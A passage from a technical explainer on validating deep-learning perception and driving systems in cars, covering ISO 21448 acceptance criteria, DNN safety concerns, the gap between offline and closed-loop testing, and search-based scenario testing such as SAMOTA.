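- Acceptance requires that testing covered the specified uses and identified triggering conditions, that the car can reach a low-risk state when necessary, and that sufficient testing revealed no dangerous unintended behaviour.
- Conditional acceptance applies when such behaviour did occur but the developer has evidence that the risk is not unreasonable.
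- Rejection applies otherwise, and sends the developers back to modify the function.

After each modification, the developer also has to decide what to test again. ISO allowed a narrower retest if the developer could justify it, which is easier for a braking limit than for a retrained DNN.

The 2022 standard added a clause that requires developers to monitor the function after release, both to check their risk estimates and to find risks that emerge as traffic and surroundings change.

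### How safe, and how would anyone know?

An acceptance criterion sets the acceptable level of risk on the road, and a validation target specifies the test result that would justify believing the criterion is met. ISO's examples are a criterion of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, and a target of no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. The developer has to supply X and Y, and the calculation relating them depends on how confident the developer wants to be. One criterion may need several targets, for example one for needless braking on motorways and another for missed pedestrians in towns.

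Several principles can justify a criterion. Under GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be significantly riskier overall than comparable existing ones. A positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing risk until the effort is out of proportion to the gain. A criterion can also be based on a physical comparison. For a lane-keeping system that steers when it should not, ISO suggests comparing the disturbance with a gust of side wind, which drivers can handle.

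GAMAB permits trade-offs, so a brake that prevented many pedestrian deaths could pass even if it caused a few more rear-end collisions. ISO limits these trade-offs by also requiring that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Its 2019 example was a particular structure that triggers excessive braking every time a car passes it. This requirement is especially important for DNNs, because a detector could meet an overall accident target while regularly missing people in wheelchairs, who make up only a small share of the pedestrians it encounters.

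### What the standard demands about weather and light

SOTIF's binding requirements are short. Putze and colleagues found that the standard uses "shall" only in the objectives that open each clause, and that these objectives are abstract. The developer has to identify triggering conditions systematically, show that the system behaves as expected in known hazardous scenarios, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. According to the guidance in the 2019 text, which lists weather and glare among the factors to consider, a rising sun can impair a camera, rain and snow can affect radar, and a heavy woollen coat can affect ultrasonic sensors.

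ISO does not set a minimum number of hours in fog or a lowest sun angle. The developer decides which conditions to test, how finely to divide them and how to combine them. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* criticises a draft of the standard for its lack of detail on how to combine simulation with proving-ground tests and real driving. According to Borg and colleagues, it is up to each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Putze and colleagues say that a developer need not quantify any risk.

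Some of this freedom is sensible, because a woollen coat affects a parking sensor but hardly affects a camera. But two developers can both claim to follow ISO 21448 with very different amounts of evidence, so the claim means little unless they also state their criteria, targets and tested conditions.

According to DIN, ISO's functional safety working group began revising the standard on 14 October 2025. ISO's project page for the new edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, still gives the same scope as the 2022 standard, so there is no sign yet that the new edition will add fixed environmental tests.

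### Fourteen concerns about deep learning

ISO's causal chain does not cover why a DNN has a weakness. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, add a link at the start of the chain, the "safety concern", which they define as the source of a functional insufficiency in a DNN. They expanded an earlier list of nine concerns to fourteen. The examples in the table apply their list to a pedestrian brake.

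| Origin | Safety concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail | "Dusk" covers countless combinations of light, clothing and background |
| Open world | The data do not cover the ODD | Few images show people with the sun behind them |
| Open world | Conditions change over time | New kinds of scooter appear, and the camera ages |
| Data | Test data leak into development | Nearly identical images of one person are in both the training and test sets |
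| Data | Labels are poor | Labellers overlook people hidden by glare |
| Data | The data are biased | Walkers far outnumber wheelchair users |
| Data | Development data differ from data in use | Engineers train the DNN on images from a different camera |
| DNN | Training choices have side effects | Extra emphasis on rare cases worsens detection in common ones |
| DNN | Uncertainty estimates are unreliable | The DNN is highly confident about an input unlike its training data |
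| DNN | The DNN is brittle | It detects a person in one image and misses them in the next, almost identical one |
| DNN | People cannot understand how it works | Engineers cannot tell which parts of an outline it relies on |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and result diverge | Two DNNs with equal scores miss different people |
| Evaluation | Performance measures ignore safety | A missed person 10 metres away counts the same as one 200 metres away |
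| Evaluation | Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | No test image shows a person lying on the road |

Some of these concerns fit the definition better than others. Unrepresentative data can directly make a DNN worse at detecting people against the sun. Leaked test data inflate the DNN's test results without making its detection worse, so a hazardous scenario may remain in the unknown area. Performance measures that ignore safety have a similar effect. Developers therefore need to improve the DNN in some cases and the evaluation in others.

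Brittleness means that small changes in an image can cause large changes in the output, even when a person would interpret the scene the same way. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which pasting a guitar onto a picture of a monkey led a DNN to detect a person. In a moving car, brittleness can make detections appear and disappear from image to image, and the software that tracks objects may then lose a pedestrian.

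Unreliable confidence scores are a problem because the braking system compares the DNN's score with a threshold. Many DNNs divide a total score of one among a fixed list of classes, even when the object belongs to none of them. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading such a score as the probability that the DNN is right. Engineers can calibrate the scores against labelled data, but the calibration gets worse on out-of-distribution inputs, where a warning would be most useful. SMIRK's separate check for such inputs can reject a false detection, but it cannot recover a pedestrian the DNN missed.

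A wrong output is not always dangerous. If a DNN mistakes a sign it has never seen for another sign, and both require drivers to stop, the car still stops. The remedy for a dangerous output depends on its cause. Training on more backlit images may help a DNN that has seen too few of them, but it will do little if glare has erased a person from the camera image. A different kind of sensor would help more in that case.

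### Scenarios nobody has imagined

The main criticism of SOTIF is that nobody can show that a list of hazardous scenarios is complete, because nobody can list the unknown ones. Abrecht and colleagues agree that the ODD is too complex and open for developers to anticipate every rare case, especially at the pixel level, where the possible combinations are practically infinite. They add that this is true of any automated driving system, with or without a DNN.

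SOTIF requires engineers to limit the remaining risk, but they don't have to list every possible cause. If a test fleet drives long enough in representative traffic without braking needlessly, engineers can estimate an upper limit on how often needless braking happens, whatever the causes. After release, they can monitor vehicles to check the estimate and find new hazards.

This answers the logical objection but leaves practical ones. The limit applies only to conditions like those of the test drives, so results from a summer in Spain are weak evidence for a winter in Norway. It also becomes less reliable as traffic changes or engineers retrain the DNN. For very rare hazards, the necessary distance can exceed what any fleet could drive before release, so engineers have to gather part of the evidence while customers are already exposed to the risk.

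Monitoring also finds some failures more easily than others. A driver will notice ghost braking, and the car can easily record it. If the DNN misses a pedestrian who steps back before being hit, the car may record nothing, because its software never detected the pedestrian. To find such cases, the car needs a second source of information, such as a log of radar tracks on a collision course that the DNN did not confirm as people. Many of these tracks will be signs and parked cars, and someone has to sort through them.

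## Why is accuracy on single images not enough?

A DNN's accuracy on labelled images is the easiest evidence for a developer to collect under either standard, but two DNNs with the same accuracy can drive very differently. An error can change how the car moves, and so change the next image its camera records. Once the car has drifted off course, the camera records views that the test set lacks. Missed detections also tend to occur in consecutive images, and some matter far more than others.

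### Small errors in a closed loop

Suppose a steering DNN keeps a car pointing 1° to the left of the correct direction at 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second). The car drifts sideways at 8.33 × sin 1° ≈ 0.15 metres per second. At ten images a second, it moves only about 1.5 centimetres sideways between images, but after ten seconds it has moved nearly 1.5 metres, enough to leave the lane. In an offline test, where the recorded car never drifts, the same DNN would have a mean error of only 1°.

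The loop can also correct errors. If the DNN steers right whenever the car is left of centre, the drift stops. The pattern of the errors therefore matters as well as their size. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) points out that random errors may only make a car wobble around its path, while a long-lasting error in one direction ends in a crash. A DNN whose steering error alternates between 1° left and 1° right has the same mean absolute error as one that always steers 1° too far left.

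Error accumulation matters less for an emergency brake such as SMIRK, because its DNN's outputs don't affect what the camera records until it brakes. Ul Haq and colleagues argue that offline testing would be enough for a DNN that only warns the driver, because its errors cannot build up. Offline testing seems insufficient even then, because such a DNN can still miss the same person in every image.

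### Misses that come in runs

SMIRK's requirements allow its DNN to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in 7% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. If they were fully dependent, so that a DNN that misses the first image also misses the next four, the chance would be 7%. The same test score is consistent with both figures, although they differ by a factor of about 40,000.

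Intermediate cases are easy to calculate. If *q* is the chance that one miss follows another, the chance of five misses in a row, starting from a given image, is 0.07 × q⁴:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 7% (independent) | 0.00017% |
| 50% | 0.44% |
| 80% | 2.9% |
| 100% (fully dependent) | 7% |

A detector facing low sun or dark clothing would probably fall near the bottom of this table, because the view hardly changes in the 1.5 metres that SMIRK's car moves between images.

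Dependence between images also reduces the effective size of a test set. Suppose a test set contains 100 recorded approaches to a pedestrian, with 40 images each. A miss rate of 7% means 280 missed images, which could be two or three from each approach or every image from seven of them. The car would probably stop for everyone in the first case but would fail to brake for seven people in the second. In the second case, the test also has only 100 independent trials instead of 4,000, so the standard error of the estimated miss rate rises from 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

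SMIRK partly deals with this by requiring that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector has at most one miss. This requirement is stricter than it may appear, because a detector that misses 7% of the time, independently in each image, would stay within the limit in only 95.8% of sequences. To reach 99%, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3% if its misses were independent, and 1% if they were fully dependent.

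Scattered misses can be harmful too, depending on the software that tracks objects. Some systems ignore an object until the detector has found it in several consecutive images, which reduces braking for objects that aren't there. If a system requires four consecutive detections, and the detector misses a person in every fourth image, the system never confirms the person even though the detector finds them in 75% of images. Unstable labels cause similar problems, as in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car's software kept reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle.

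### What an average leaves out

Two detectors that each find 99 of 100 objects have the same detection rate, even if one misses a parked car 80 metres away and the other misses a child in the lane 10 metres ahead. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) criticise standard detection measures for this problem. At worst, these measures penalise every mistake equally, whatever the scene.

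Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in particular situations. Codevilla and colleagues examined networks that choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right in real dashboard videos. One network was right 78% of the time overall and 90% of the time on straight stretches, but only 32% of the time in turns. Most driving is straight, so turns have little effect on the overall figure.

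An obvious remedy is to give more weight to the mistakes that matter. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested which offline measures best predict driving performance. They installed 16 lidar-based detectors, one at a time, in the same driving system and drove each over 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator. They correlated each offline measure with the number of collisions and with a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none.

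| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average precision, weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Average precision summarises the trade-off between missed objects and false detections. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by enough, here 70%. The nuScenes score instead uses the distance between the boxes' centres, which is fairer for detecting pedestrians because a small position error can leave a narrow box with no overlap. The score also rises with accurate estimates of size, direction and speed.

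Schreier and colleagues weighted average precision by the inverse of distance, so that an object at 10 metres counted eight times as much as one at 80. This raised the metric's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, because the weighting favours cautious systems that complete less of the route. For a safety argument, the collision result matters more. But distance is only a rough guide to danger, since a child running into the lane 30 metres ahead may pose a greater risk of collision than a parked car 10 metres away.

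These correlations are encouraging for offline testing, but the team calculated the offline measures from data recorded while each detector was driving. The test images therefore included the consequences of the detector's own mistakes, which a fixed public dataset would not. Half of the detectors had also received only half the usual training, and a ranking is easier to predict when quality varies widely. All 16 detectors fed the same planner, so the correlations might not hold with a different one. Even an accurate ranking doesn't show that the best detector is safe.

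The last two rows of the table come from running the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and comparing the two planned paths. Philion and colleagues proposed a related measure, and people sided with it in 79% of the scenes where it disagreed with standard measures. Schreier and colleagues found that simpler versions of this measure predicted driving performance less well than average precision did. They did not test Philion's measure itself, so the results don't directly conflict, but human approval is weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

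### Views that the recordings lack

Most driving datasets come from competent drivers who stay near the centre of the lane. If a DNN lets the car drift half a metre to the left and turn slightly towards the kerb, the camera records a view that is rare in these datasets. Recording more competent driving would not help much, because it seldom produces such views.

Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 steering models, drove them through a simulated town in unfamiliar weather, and compared the share of trips each model completed with its mean squared steering error on recorded driving data. Among the better half of the models, the correlation was only 0.39. When the recordings included some in which the researchers had briefly disturbed the steering, the correlation rose to 0.54. With images from two extra cameras, facing 30° to the left and right, it reached 0.77. The side cameras show roughly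 what the main camera would record if the car had turned off course, so the test also covers whether the model would steer back.

Using absolute instead of squared error on the original images also helped, giving 0.61. Weighting errors by speed or summing them over successive images brought no improvement, although both ideas follow from the way errors accumulate. In one comparison, two models had similar offline errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

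More recently, *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied junctions in simulators built from recordings of real drives. It measured how often a driving model's plan strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path within two seconds. This happened in 2–3% of images inside junctions when the model started from positions the human had reached, and in 12% when it drove on from positions it had reached by itself.

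### Three steering networks, tested both ways

Ul Haq and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of testing. They took three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a 2016 competition run by the online school Udacity and tested them in PreScan, a commercial simulator. The 90 test scenarios together covered every pair of values for 32 features of the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings.

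They first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They matched 92 of 100 simulated drives to stretches of real video with similar steering angles and compared each network's errors on the two. The average difference was 0.7° for Autumn, 0.6° for Komanda and 2.0° for Chauffeur. They accepted differences of up to 2.5°, which covered about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and Komanda but only 66% for Chauffeur. They concluded that simulated images were a reliable alternative, but the tolerance was generous. It equals the error at which a network failed their offline test, so a network could pass easily on real images, fail on simulated ones and still count as consistent.

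For the main comparison, the researchers treated an online run as unsafe if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. To set a matching offline limit, they assumed a speed of 30 km/h and 2.7 seconds for a driver to react:

8.33 m/s × 2.7 s × sin 2.5° ≈ 1 m

A network therefore failed offline if its mean error over a scenario was 2.5° or more. This limit is lenient because at 60 km/h the same error takes the car two metres off course. The formula also treats the error as a fixed error in the car's direction, but if the front wheels pointed 2.5° the wrong way throughout, a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase would follow a curve and end up about four metres off course. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changed the counts, but offline testing was still too optimistic.

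| Network | Passed both tests | Passed offline, unsafe online | Failed offline, safe online | Failed both tests | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the network passed offline but then drove unsafely. In one, the offline error was below 1° in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. In the two exceptions, the network failed offline but drove safely. Both were close to the limits, and the researchers attribute them to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

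Passing the offline test hardly changed the odds that a run would be unsafe online. Of the 194 runs that passed offline, 150 (77%) were unsafe online, compared with 83% of all runs across the three networks. Large offline errors were a reliable warning, since 74 of the 76 runs that failed offline were also unsafe online. But the networks drove so badly in general that even a random warning would usually have been right.

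Developers could still save time if they knew when to trust offline results. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such situations by applying an algorithm that learns if-then rules to more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation. No rule predicted agreement between offline and online results with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks. Curved roads predicted disagreement for Autumn with 95% accuracy, but weakly predicted agreement for Chauffeur, because Chauffeur did badly on curves in both kinds of test.

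### A replication with a different answer

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated the earlier version of the experiment, published as *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), and objected to two parts of its method. First, the method averaged errors over a whole scenario. A network that is 0.5° off for 57 seconds and 20° off for the last three has a mean error of about 1.5°, so it passes. Second, the method took the correct answers from the simulator's autopilot, which stayed in its lane and so recorded different images from the ones the network received as it drifted out.

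Stocco and colleagues trained their own versions of Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track, and trained separate versions to drive a simulated twin of the car. They caused failures by corrupting the camera images with effects such as blur and fog. For each failure, they scored only the last three seconds before the car left the track, using the steering angle from the most similar training image as the correct one.

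With this method, offline and online results in simulation agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn and between 81% and 86% for Chauffeur, where the paper's text and table differ. According to the table, the earlier method of averaging over whole scenarios made the offline test miss 11 of Autumn's 18 simulated failures and nine of Chauffeur's, while the new method missed two of Autumn's and none of Chauffeur's.

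The replication shows that a network's errors before a crash are often large enough to detect in single images, so the steady build-up of tiny errors is not the whole explanation. It does not show that offline testing can replace online testing, because someone has to run the car until it fails to identify the last three seconds before the failure. A developer with only a fixed dataset has neither the time of failure nor the images from that run. Corrupted images may also cause errors that are more sudden than the gradual drift Ul Haq and colleagues described.

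Both studies used small lane-keeping networks from 2016, and the only physical vehicle was a model car with a top speed of about 5 km/h. Neither involved a pedestrian detector or a brake, so their percentages do not apply to a system like SMIRK.

### Newer models and better offline scores

Newer end-to-end models are much larger and plan a path several seconds ahead, and researchers have improved the offline tests as well. In the benchmark NAVSIM, a model plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment, and a program works out what would happen if the car followed the plan while all other traffic moved as recorded. The score combines five measures:

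PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · TTC + 2 · C + 5 · EP) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because the formula multiplies by NC and DAC, a plan that causes a crash or leaves the road can score zero even if it is smooth.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published offline scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes on which other traffic reacts to the car. The older offline measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had no significant relation to the closed-loop score across seven models. The NAVSIM score ranked eight models in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive (rank correlation 0.90).

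That figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight models, and the same model's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs. Some models also changed rank. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, although the scoring rules they used for this comparison report slow driving separately. Under the benchmark's other set of rules, two such penalties (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does (0.5). A closed-loop score can therefore also be a poor measure of safety, so developers need to see collisions separately.

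Testing on recorded traffic also introduces errors. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, the recording cannot show that vehicle braking or swerving in response. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that offline measures often penalise valid alternatives, such as waiting behind a cyclist when the recorded driver overtook. It recommends treating NAVSIM-style scores as "proxy evidence" and combining them with a closed-loop test.

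The second version of NAVSIM is designed to add some of the missing views. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a two-stage test in which the model plans again from artificial images of places the car might have reached after four seconds. The test's scores correlated strongly with closed-loop scores from another simulator, especially for learned planners.

Gao and colleagues found a large gap between planned and completed turns at ordinary junctions. The four released models with scores on the second version of NAVSIM all scored close to the human driver on that benchmark, and 86–95% of their planned turns succeeded under a strict rule. In closed-loop simulation, they completed only 9–68% of turns under a more relaxed rule, depending on the model and simulator, while a replay of the human drive completed 88–100%. Most failures had little to do with traffic. The car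 usually left the road, hit something beside it, stalled or missed the turn.

The team then rotated the car by 4° as it entered junctions that a model normally handled, and between a fifth and a third of the turns failed, in a direction that depended on the model. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres instead caused one failure in 176 runs. The team also corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, and about half of the failed turns succeeded. Corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed almost none. This is strong evidence that small heading errors cause many of the failures, because the team changed the errors directly instead of only observing a correlation.

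*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that more frequent replanning and shorter plans do not necessarily close the gap unless the model also receives useful feedback. Training on the model's own mistakes looks more promising. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that completed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training it on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and then letting it drive and teaching it what to do from wherever it ended up raised it to 76%.

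Closed-loop results also have limits. One model completed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another, so success in a single simulator is weak evidence that a model will work on real roads.

### Where offline tests are useful

Speed is the main argument for offline testing. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate the offline measures for a detector and three days to test it in the simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to half an hour to run a single scenario. Online testing is too slow to cover every combination of conditions, so engineers use search methods to look for scenarios likely to cause failures. They can screen every new version of a DNN offline first and train any version with large errors further before spending days on simulation.

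Developers can also make offline tests more informative by using recorded sequences and scoring each encounter as a whole. For the pedestrian brake, they could record how far away the person was when the DNN first detected them reliably. At 15 metres per second, a first detection at 18 metres would leave room to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one. They could also report results separately for children, wheelchair users and people seen against a low sun. Checking whether the DNN keeps detecting the person once the car brakes would still require a closed-loop test.

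## How is a whole driving system tested with scenarios?

Before running a closed-loop test, engineers have to decide what counts as a failure and describe the situation precisely enough for a simulator to run it. "A pedestrian crosses from behind a parked car" is too vague, because it could mean a toddler 5 metres ahead or a jogger 50 metres ahead, and a car may stop in time for one but hit the other.

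### From a sentence to an executable test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for scenarios, which later researchers have adopted. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario expresses it as parameters with ranges of values, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range. The levels reflect conflicting needs during development under ISO 26262. Experts who carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) discuss situations in ordinary language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges, and testers need exact values to repeat a test.

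In the functional scenario used here, an adult walks out from behind a parked car into the path of the ego vehicle on a straight urban street. The ranges in the table are illustrative.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 20–50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Distance ahead at which the person comes into view | 10–40 m | 20 m |
| Walking speed | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 1 m/s |
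| Gap between the parked car and the ego vehicle's path | 0.3–1.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Braking that the road surface allows | 5–8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |

A logical scenario can also state how often each value occurs in real traffic and how values relate to one another. For example, Menzel and colleagues suggest requiring an overtaking vehicle to be faster than the one it overtakes.

A concrete scenario becomes a test case when it is combined with criteria for passing and failing, according to the definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the preliminary SOTIF standard. Engineers also have to choose where to run the test, such as in a simulator or on a track.

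In closed-loop tests, testers can script the pedestrian's walk but not the car's path, which the driving system determines. Even a concrete scenario therefore usually fixes the starting conditions and a trigger, such as "the person steps out when the car is 20 metres away". *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) finds the 2018 definition confusing on this point and distinguishes concrete scenarios that give whole trajectories from those that only fix attributes.

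ISO 34502, published in November 2022, gives guidance on a scenario-based process for evaluating the safety of automated driving systems during product development. It covers only limited-access highways, such as motorways, and excludes misuse, the human-machine interface and cybersecurity. A developer could use it for Menzel and colleagues' example of a car following a truck round a motorway bend, but not for the parked-car scenario or for driver-assistance systems such as SMIRK. SOTIF also covers town streets and foreseeable misuse, so following ISO 34502 gives a developer only part of the evidence SOTIF requires.

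### What happens during a run

In each short time step of a closed-loop run, the simulator moves the car according to the driving system's commands, moves the other road users and updates the scene. In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) check every new scene against a list of safety requirements. The test program calculates the degree of violation for each requirement, and the run fails if this exceeds a threshold at any step.

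Small delays in this loop have large effects. In the concrete scenario, the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the system takes 0.5 seconds to detect the person and apply the brakes, the stopping distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 6.9 + 12.1 = 19 m

The car stops a metre short of the person. If the DNN instead detects the person five images later, at ten images a second, the car travels another 6.9 metres before it brakes. It then needs about 26 metres to stop but has only 20, so it hits the person at about 35 km/h.

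Whether the first run passes depends on the criterion. There is no collision, but the smallest distance is 1 metre and the TTC falls to about half a second just before the car stops. A developer who requires a TTC of at least one second would fail this run, even though it would pass if the only requirement were to avoid a collision. The stricter criterion leaves a margin for a wetter road or slower detection than in the test, but it also counts some successful emergency stops as failures.

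Published tests use quite different failure criteria. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an emergency braking system much like SMIRK and looked for runs in which the car hit a pedestrian at more than 30 km/h, so an impact at 25 km/h would not count as a critical failure. Ul Haq and colleagues checked six requirements for Pylot, an open-source automated driving system. The car had to follow the centre of its lane, avoid vehicles, pedestrians and fixed objects, obey traffic rules, and reach its destination in time. The last requirement is needed because a car that never moves would satisfy most of the others.

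The parked-car scenario cannot reveal needless braking, because braking is the correct response there. Testers need a second scenario in which the same person walks up to the kerb and waits. A car that brakes for everybody near the road would pass the first test but fail this one.

### Searching for failures

With ten values for each of the five parameters, the logical scenario contains 100,000 concrete scenarios. Running them all would take almost a year at five minutes each, the fast end of the range Ul Haq and colleagues report for one simulation of Pylot.

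Engineers can sample at random instead. If 1% of the scenarios lead to a failure, 24 random runs, or about two hours of simulation, have only a 21% chance of finding one. Unlike more sophisticated methods, though, random sampling can estimate how often the car would fail in that situation. The estimate is the share of failed runs, provided the engineers draw the values according to how often they occur in traffic.

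Combinatorial design spreads a small number of runs more evenly by choosing scenarios so that every pair of parameter values occurs in at least one of them. This takes a little over 100 runs in the example. Such a set would include a fast car together with a short distance, but it could miss a failure that also requires a slippery road. Ul Haq and colleagues covered every combination of four attribute values for Pylot, which took 587 scenarios. Menzel and colleagues noted in 2018 that such methods are systematic but do not show when coverage is sufficient. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) still found no agreed definition of coverage.

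Search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. They need a fitness function, which scores how close each run came to failure. A pass or fail result is little help, because a car that stops 5 metres from a person and one that stops 10 centimetres away both pass. If the score is the smallest distance to the person, the second run ranks as closer to failure. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the scenarios that came closest to failure, combines the values of two of them (crossover), changes some values slightly (mutation), simulates the new scenarios and repeats.

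In *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (2016), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues used multi-objective search to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The search minimised three scores at once: the time to collision (TTC), the distance between car and pedestrian, and the pedestrian's distance from the areas where the system should give a warning. It did better than random generation and found possible errors that experts testing by hand had missed.

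### One search algorithm step by step

Evolutionary search needs many runs, and each run is slow. One remedy is a surrogate model, a cheap formula that engineers fit to past simulations so that it predicts the score of a new scenario without running it. SAMOTA, the algorithm that Ul Haq and colleagues developed for Pylot, uses surrogates as follows:

1. It simulates a small, varied set of scenarios and stores how close each came to violating each requirement.
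2. For every requirement that no scenario has violated yet, it fits three types of surrogate model to all the stored results and combines their predictions.
3. It runs an evolutionary search on these predictions alone. For each requirement, it keeps the scenario with the worst predicted outcome and the one on which the three models disagree most.
4. It simulates those scenarios in full and stores the results. The uncertain ones are worth simulating because they improve the surrogates most.
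5. It takes the 20% of stored scenarios that came closest to violating a requirement, sorts them into clusters of similar ones, and fits a separate surrogate to each cluster. It searches each cluster for a still worse scenario and simulates the best candidate.
6. It drops the requirements that the car has now violated and returns to step 2 until time runs out.

The team ran SAMOTA, random search and two evolutionary algorithms without surrogates 20 times each, for two hours each time, and counted how many of the six requirements the car violated. SAMOTA beat random search with an effect size of 0.81, or 0.82 when it started with the results of the 587 combinatorial scenarios. An effect size of 0.5 would mean that neither method tends to do better, while 0.81 means that a randomly chosen SAMOTA run has an 81% chance of beating a randomly chosen random-search run, counting ties as half.

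The two algorithms without surrogates did not do significantly better than random search. In two hours they completed only about five generations of scenarios, while SAMOTA completed more than 800, using surrogate predictions for nearly all of them. The 587 earlier results helped SAMOTA only during roughly the first hour. Simulating them would have taken 49 to 98 hours, so they are worth using only if a developer already has them.

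This is good evidence that surrogates help when simulation time is short, although it comes from one driving system in one simulator. The count of violated requirements is also a coarse measure, because a test suite that finds one way the car can hit a pedestrian scores the same as one that finds fifty.

### Describing where the car fails

A list of failed scenarios does not show what they have in common. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues therefore combined evolutionary search with decision trees in their 2018 study of the emergency brake. The trees split the scenarios by simple conditions such as "the pedestrian moves at 7.2 km/h or faster". In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 scenarios were critical. The share was 69% among those with a bend radius of 10 to 40 metres, a fast pedestrian and a certain range of walking directions. The algorithm then searched mainly within groups that had a high share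 of critical scenarios, built a new tree from the results, and repeated this five to seven times in 24 hours.

Over 15 runs, the method found 731 distinct critical scenarios, compared with 411 for the same evolutionary search without trees. The critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the input space to 3.5%. Three engineers at the supplier IEE found the regions understandable and plausible. On a bend, a pedestrian enters the camera's field of view late, which leaves little time to brake.

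About 70% of the distinct scenarios from this method were critical (731 of 1,045). This percentage does not estimate how often the brake fails on the road, because the algorithm was designed to search for failures.

Testing with reinforcement learning changes the surroundings while the car is driving. The learning program observes the run, chooses an action at each step, and receives a reward when the car gets closer to violating a requirement. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) reports that this method found significantly more violations than random search or evolutionary methods. The study didn't compare it with SAMOTA, which relies on surrogate models, because the researchers thought an accurate surrogate was unrealistic for tests of up to 2,500 actions.

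### Tests of newer driving models

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end models. Some are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text and output driving actions. Testers can treat these systems as black boxes, so scenario tests apply to them with little change. Researchers have mainly changed which scenarios they compare.

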